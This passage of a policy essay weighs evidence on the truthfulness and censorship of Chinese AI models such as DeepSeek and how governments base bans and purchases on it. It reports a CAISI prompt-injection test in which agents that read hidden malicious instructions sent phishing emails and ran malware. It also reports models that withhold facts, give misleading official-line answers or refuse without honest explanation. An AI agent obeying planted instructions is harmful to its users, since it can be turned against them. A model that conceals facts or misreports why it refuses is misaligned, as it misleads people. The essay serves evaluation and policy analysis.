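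The law reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* orders the Defense Department to remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind it. If the Secretary of Defense decides that AI from other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea poses a risk to national security, the law requires him only to consider a ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises this as a ban on all AI systems from those countries, which goes further than the text. Another section of the act requires the removal of DeepSeek from intelligence systems.

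Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes a later order from the Department of Homeland Security that requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek. The order was issued under a law on the security of federal supply chains, dated July 2026 and published that October. It also covers other companies' products built with DeepSeek, though agencies can request exceptions. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the stated reason is the risk to sensitive information.

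| Rule | Applies to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office memorandum, December 2025 | Language models from any country | Truthfulness and neutrality |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | Contracts in which a language model handles government data | Mainly data security, with a duty to seek factual answers |
| Defence act, Section 1532 | DeepSeek and High Flyer, and possibly other companies | Developer, ownership and national security |
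| Homeland Security order, July 2026 | DeepSeek, and products built with it | Risk to sensitive information |

Politicians have used tests of truthfulness to argue for bans on DeepSeek models. But the bans don't legally depend on the results, so a DeepSeek model that answered every political question correctly would still be banned.

### From one system to a whole country

People use these tests to support claims that range from narrow to very broad, and each broader claim needs additional evidence.

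| Claim | Evidence needed | How far existing studies reach |
|---|---|---|
| This system refuses these questions | Repeated attempts in the same language and by the same access route, with the version and date recorded | Well established for several Chinese chat services at the time of testing |
| This model withholds facts it has learned | A condition in which the model states the facts without search or hints, plus control questions if the claim is about politics | Good evidence for five Chinese models, but without matched controls |
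| This developer's models withhold facts | The same test on several of its models, including recent ones | Three models from Alibaba, and one each from DeepSeek and MiniMax |
| Models from this country are less truthful | Many independently trained models from each country, and fact-checked answers on general subjects and on subjects sensitive in each country | No study reaches this far |

A buyer often needs only the first row. If a tool doesn't answer the questions a ministry needs answered, the ministry doesn't need to know whether the model learned the facts. The ministry does need to repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, so the GSA clause's seven-day notice is useful.

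The last claim also depends heavily on the subject. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, published scores for seven models on TrustLLM, a set of tests that includes general truthfulness. DeepSeek R1 had the highest truthfulness score, 0.62 out of 1, and OpenAI's o3 had the lowest, 0.43. The two Chinese models averaged about 0.60 and the five American ones 0.53. These models are now old, and the result doesn't show that DeepSeek is reliable on Tibet, but it is evidence against the claim that Chinese models are less truthful in general.

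Foreign policy decisions sometimes depend on claims about intent, which the table doesn't cover. The Estonian service concludes from DeepSeek's answers that Beijing aims to spread a distorted view of the world in the West. The answers alone can't show that, because a company that trained its model to pass the regulator's review at home would export the same answers without anyone planning it. Sarah Cook offers more relevant evidence in an article for the think tank CEPA, where she reports that Chinese scholars and officials have openly discussed using AI to gain "discourse power" abroad. This is evidence of what some officials want, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek gave a particular answer.

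### Two purchases

Suppose a bank wants a coding assistant. Its programmers will mostly write to it in English and seldom ask about Chinese history. The bank needs to know whether the code works and is secure, and whether an outsider can take control of the assistant.

For this buyer, the most useful part of CAISI's DeepSeek report is a security test unrelated to politics. CAISI hid malicious instructions in the material that AI agents were working on, and agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow them than agents built on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware in the simulation. CAISI tested models from 2025, so the bank would have to repeat the test with current ones. It could also check whether politics affects the code by giving the assistant the same task for a sports club and for a Uyghur charity.

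Suppose Estonia's foreign ministry wants a research tool. Its staff will ask about diplomats' statements, sanctions and war crimes, in Estonian, English, Russian and probably Chinese. The Estonian service's questions are a good start. They cover what Lu Shaye, then China's ambassador to France, said in 2023 about the legal status of former Soviet republics, and why Estonia left the "16+1", a group through which China deals with central and eastern European countries. DeepSeek explained Estonia's withdrawal in English but not in Chinese, so a test in English alone would have missed the problem. The ministry should write down the correct answers before it tests any product, and include questions that are awkward for its allies as well as for China and Russia.

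The buyers also differ in how many errors they will notice. Here are invented results for two tools on 100 questions or tasks:

| | Tool P | Tool Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78 | 62 |
| Refused, or admitted ignorance | 4 | 33 |
| Wrong | 18 | 5 |

Suppose that a refusal, or an error that somebody notices, costs ten minutes of work, and an unnoticed error costs three hours. If *s* is the share of errors that nobody notices, the total cost in minutes is

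P: 220 + 3,060*s*  
Q: 380 + 850*s*

If the bank's automated checks catch every error, *s* is 0, and P takes under four hours while Q takes more than six. The two tools take the same time when *s* is about 7%. If the ministry's staff notice none of the errors, P takes about 55 hours and Q about 21. Q would still be the better choice if they caught nine errors out of ten.

P isn't always the right tool for programmers, because ordinary checks can miss a security flaw. If they miss more than about 7% of errors, the bank should prefer Q too. Each buyer would also need its own test results, since a tool that gives cautious answers about diplomacy may still produce careless code.

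American officials have accepted part of this reasoning. Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. FedScoop reports that GSA has set up a team to evaluate models for different tasks.

### When a refusal does less harm

In the Estonian test, DeepSeek gave both refusals and a fluent answer that followed the official line. It often replied that it was unable to answer when the service asked about Lu Shaye's remarks. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, it wrote politely about mutually beneficial relations and mentioned no criticism.

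The refusal is annoying, but the user knows to look elsewhere. After the second answer, a user could easily believe that Estonia had never criticised China. A junior official might put that in a briefing, and nobody would have an obvious reason to check it.

This advantage depends on the user having another source. A student whose government blocks foreign websites may learn nothing more after a refusal. The refusal also has to be recognisable and honest. The Oversight Board found that some models refused without explanation while others cited law, policy or safety, and it warned that these differences could confuse users. A user who is falsely told that a chatbot has no information about a massacre may conclude that the massacre is a rumour.

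Refusals can also do harm when no person reads them. Suppose a ministry's software uses a model to summarise 500 news articles and leaves out any that the model refuses. If most of the refused articles are about Chinese abuses, the digest will be slanted even though each summary in it is accurate. The ministry can prevent this by having the software list every refusal.

An answer that repeats a government's official line may do no harm if it is labelled as the official line. For example, an analyst who wants to know how the Chinese government justifies its claims in the South China Sea can get a useful answer from a model that recites the justification and attributes it to that government.

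### Who gains from the results

Many of the organisations that test Chinese models benefit if those models do badly. Aleph Alpha, for example, sells European models. Mistral, another European company, got the best score in Aleph Alpha's test, so the result favours buying European models more than buying from Aleph Alpha itself.

Interpretic AI and Hirundo publish modified versions of Qwen. Both reported a high rate of censorship before their changes and a low one afterwards, which are the results that benefit them. The Swiss company LatticeFlow AI sells assessments of AI systems. Its press release *Political Bias Grows as the Adoption of Chinese AI Models Accelerates* (2026) promotes what the company calls the first independent framework for measuring political bias, and offers evidence to "assess and mitigate" the risk. LatticeFlow may well be independent of the developers it tests, but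 it will find more customers if buyers think the risk is growing.

CAISI sells nothing, but it belongs to a department that aims to "ensure continued U.S. leadership in AI". It has been told to publish evaluations of Chinese models, so it is unlikely to look as hard for facts that American models withhold. Relying on the developers would not help either, because under the budget office's rule, agencies that ask for bias tests receive the ones the seller ran on its own product.

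An evaluator's interests don't by themselves make the results wrong, and academic researchers with no product to sell have found similar results. Those interests matter most in the evaluator's choices, such as which questions to ask, how to count refusals and which number to put in the headline.

Disclosure would settle some of these doubts with little extra work. If CAISI published every reply and how it was marked, readers could see whether a refusal lowers a model's propaganda score, and a European or Chinese group could mark the same replies again. If Interpretic AI and Hirundo let outsiders check their modified models against documented facts, buyers would learn whether the new answers are true or just further from the Chinese government's positions.

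Running the same questions again would show whether the original replies were typical. A team with different interests would have to write new questions to test whether the original ones were fair, because reusing them would repeat the first team's choices. If evaluators published every question, developers could train their models on them, so evaluators might publish half and give the rest to an outside auditor.

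### Acting before the evidence is complete

Governments can't always wait for such studies. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, argues this by comparing the models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 another House committee warned that the equipment threatened American networks. Small rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The Homeland Security committee thinks Chinese models are spreading in the same way, and that ordinary evaluations may not detect some differences in their behaviour.

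Governments have good reasons to act before testing is complete. Moving software from one model to another can be expensive, and a government that demands proof about every new release will always be a release behind. Even before anyone tests a Chinese model, Chinese law gives a reason to expect political restrictions in it.

The comparison with Huawei is about security and dependence, so it doesn't help much with truthfulness. If a government fears that a service will send data to China, it should say so and produce evidence about data, which a test of answers about Tiananmen can't provide. A ban on Chinese models based on truthfulness would also be poorly targeted. It would stop a bank from using a Chinese model to write code, yet let a ministry use an American model that praises the Chinese government when asked in Chinese, or one that an American company built from Qwen's weights.

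Bans also have drawbacks. The House Committee on Homeland Security itself finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. And a government that excludes foreign models because of their political answers makes it easier for other governments to do the same by their own standards.

It therefore makes sense to ask for less evidence when a measure is narrow and easy to reverse. Despite its gaps, the Estonian test is enough reason for a ministry to warn its staff about DeepSeek and to test any product on the ministry's own questions before buying. Cook's proposal that companies disclose which model their product is built on needs little more evidence, because it bans nothing and would help buyers whatever the tests find. Excluding all of a country's models for being untruthful is much harder to undo once suppliers and contracts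 have adjusted, and it would depend on the last claim in the table above, for which nobody has yet produced evidence.
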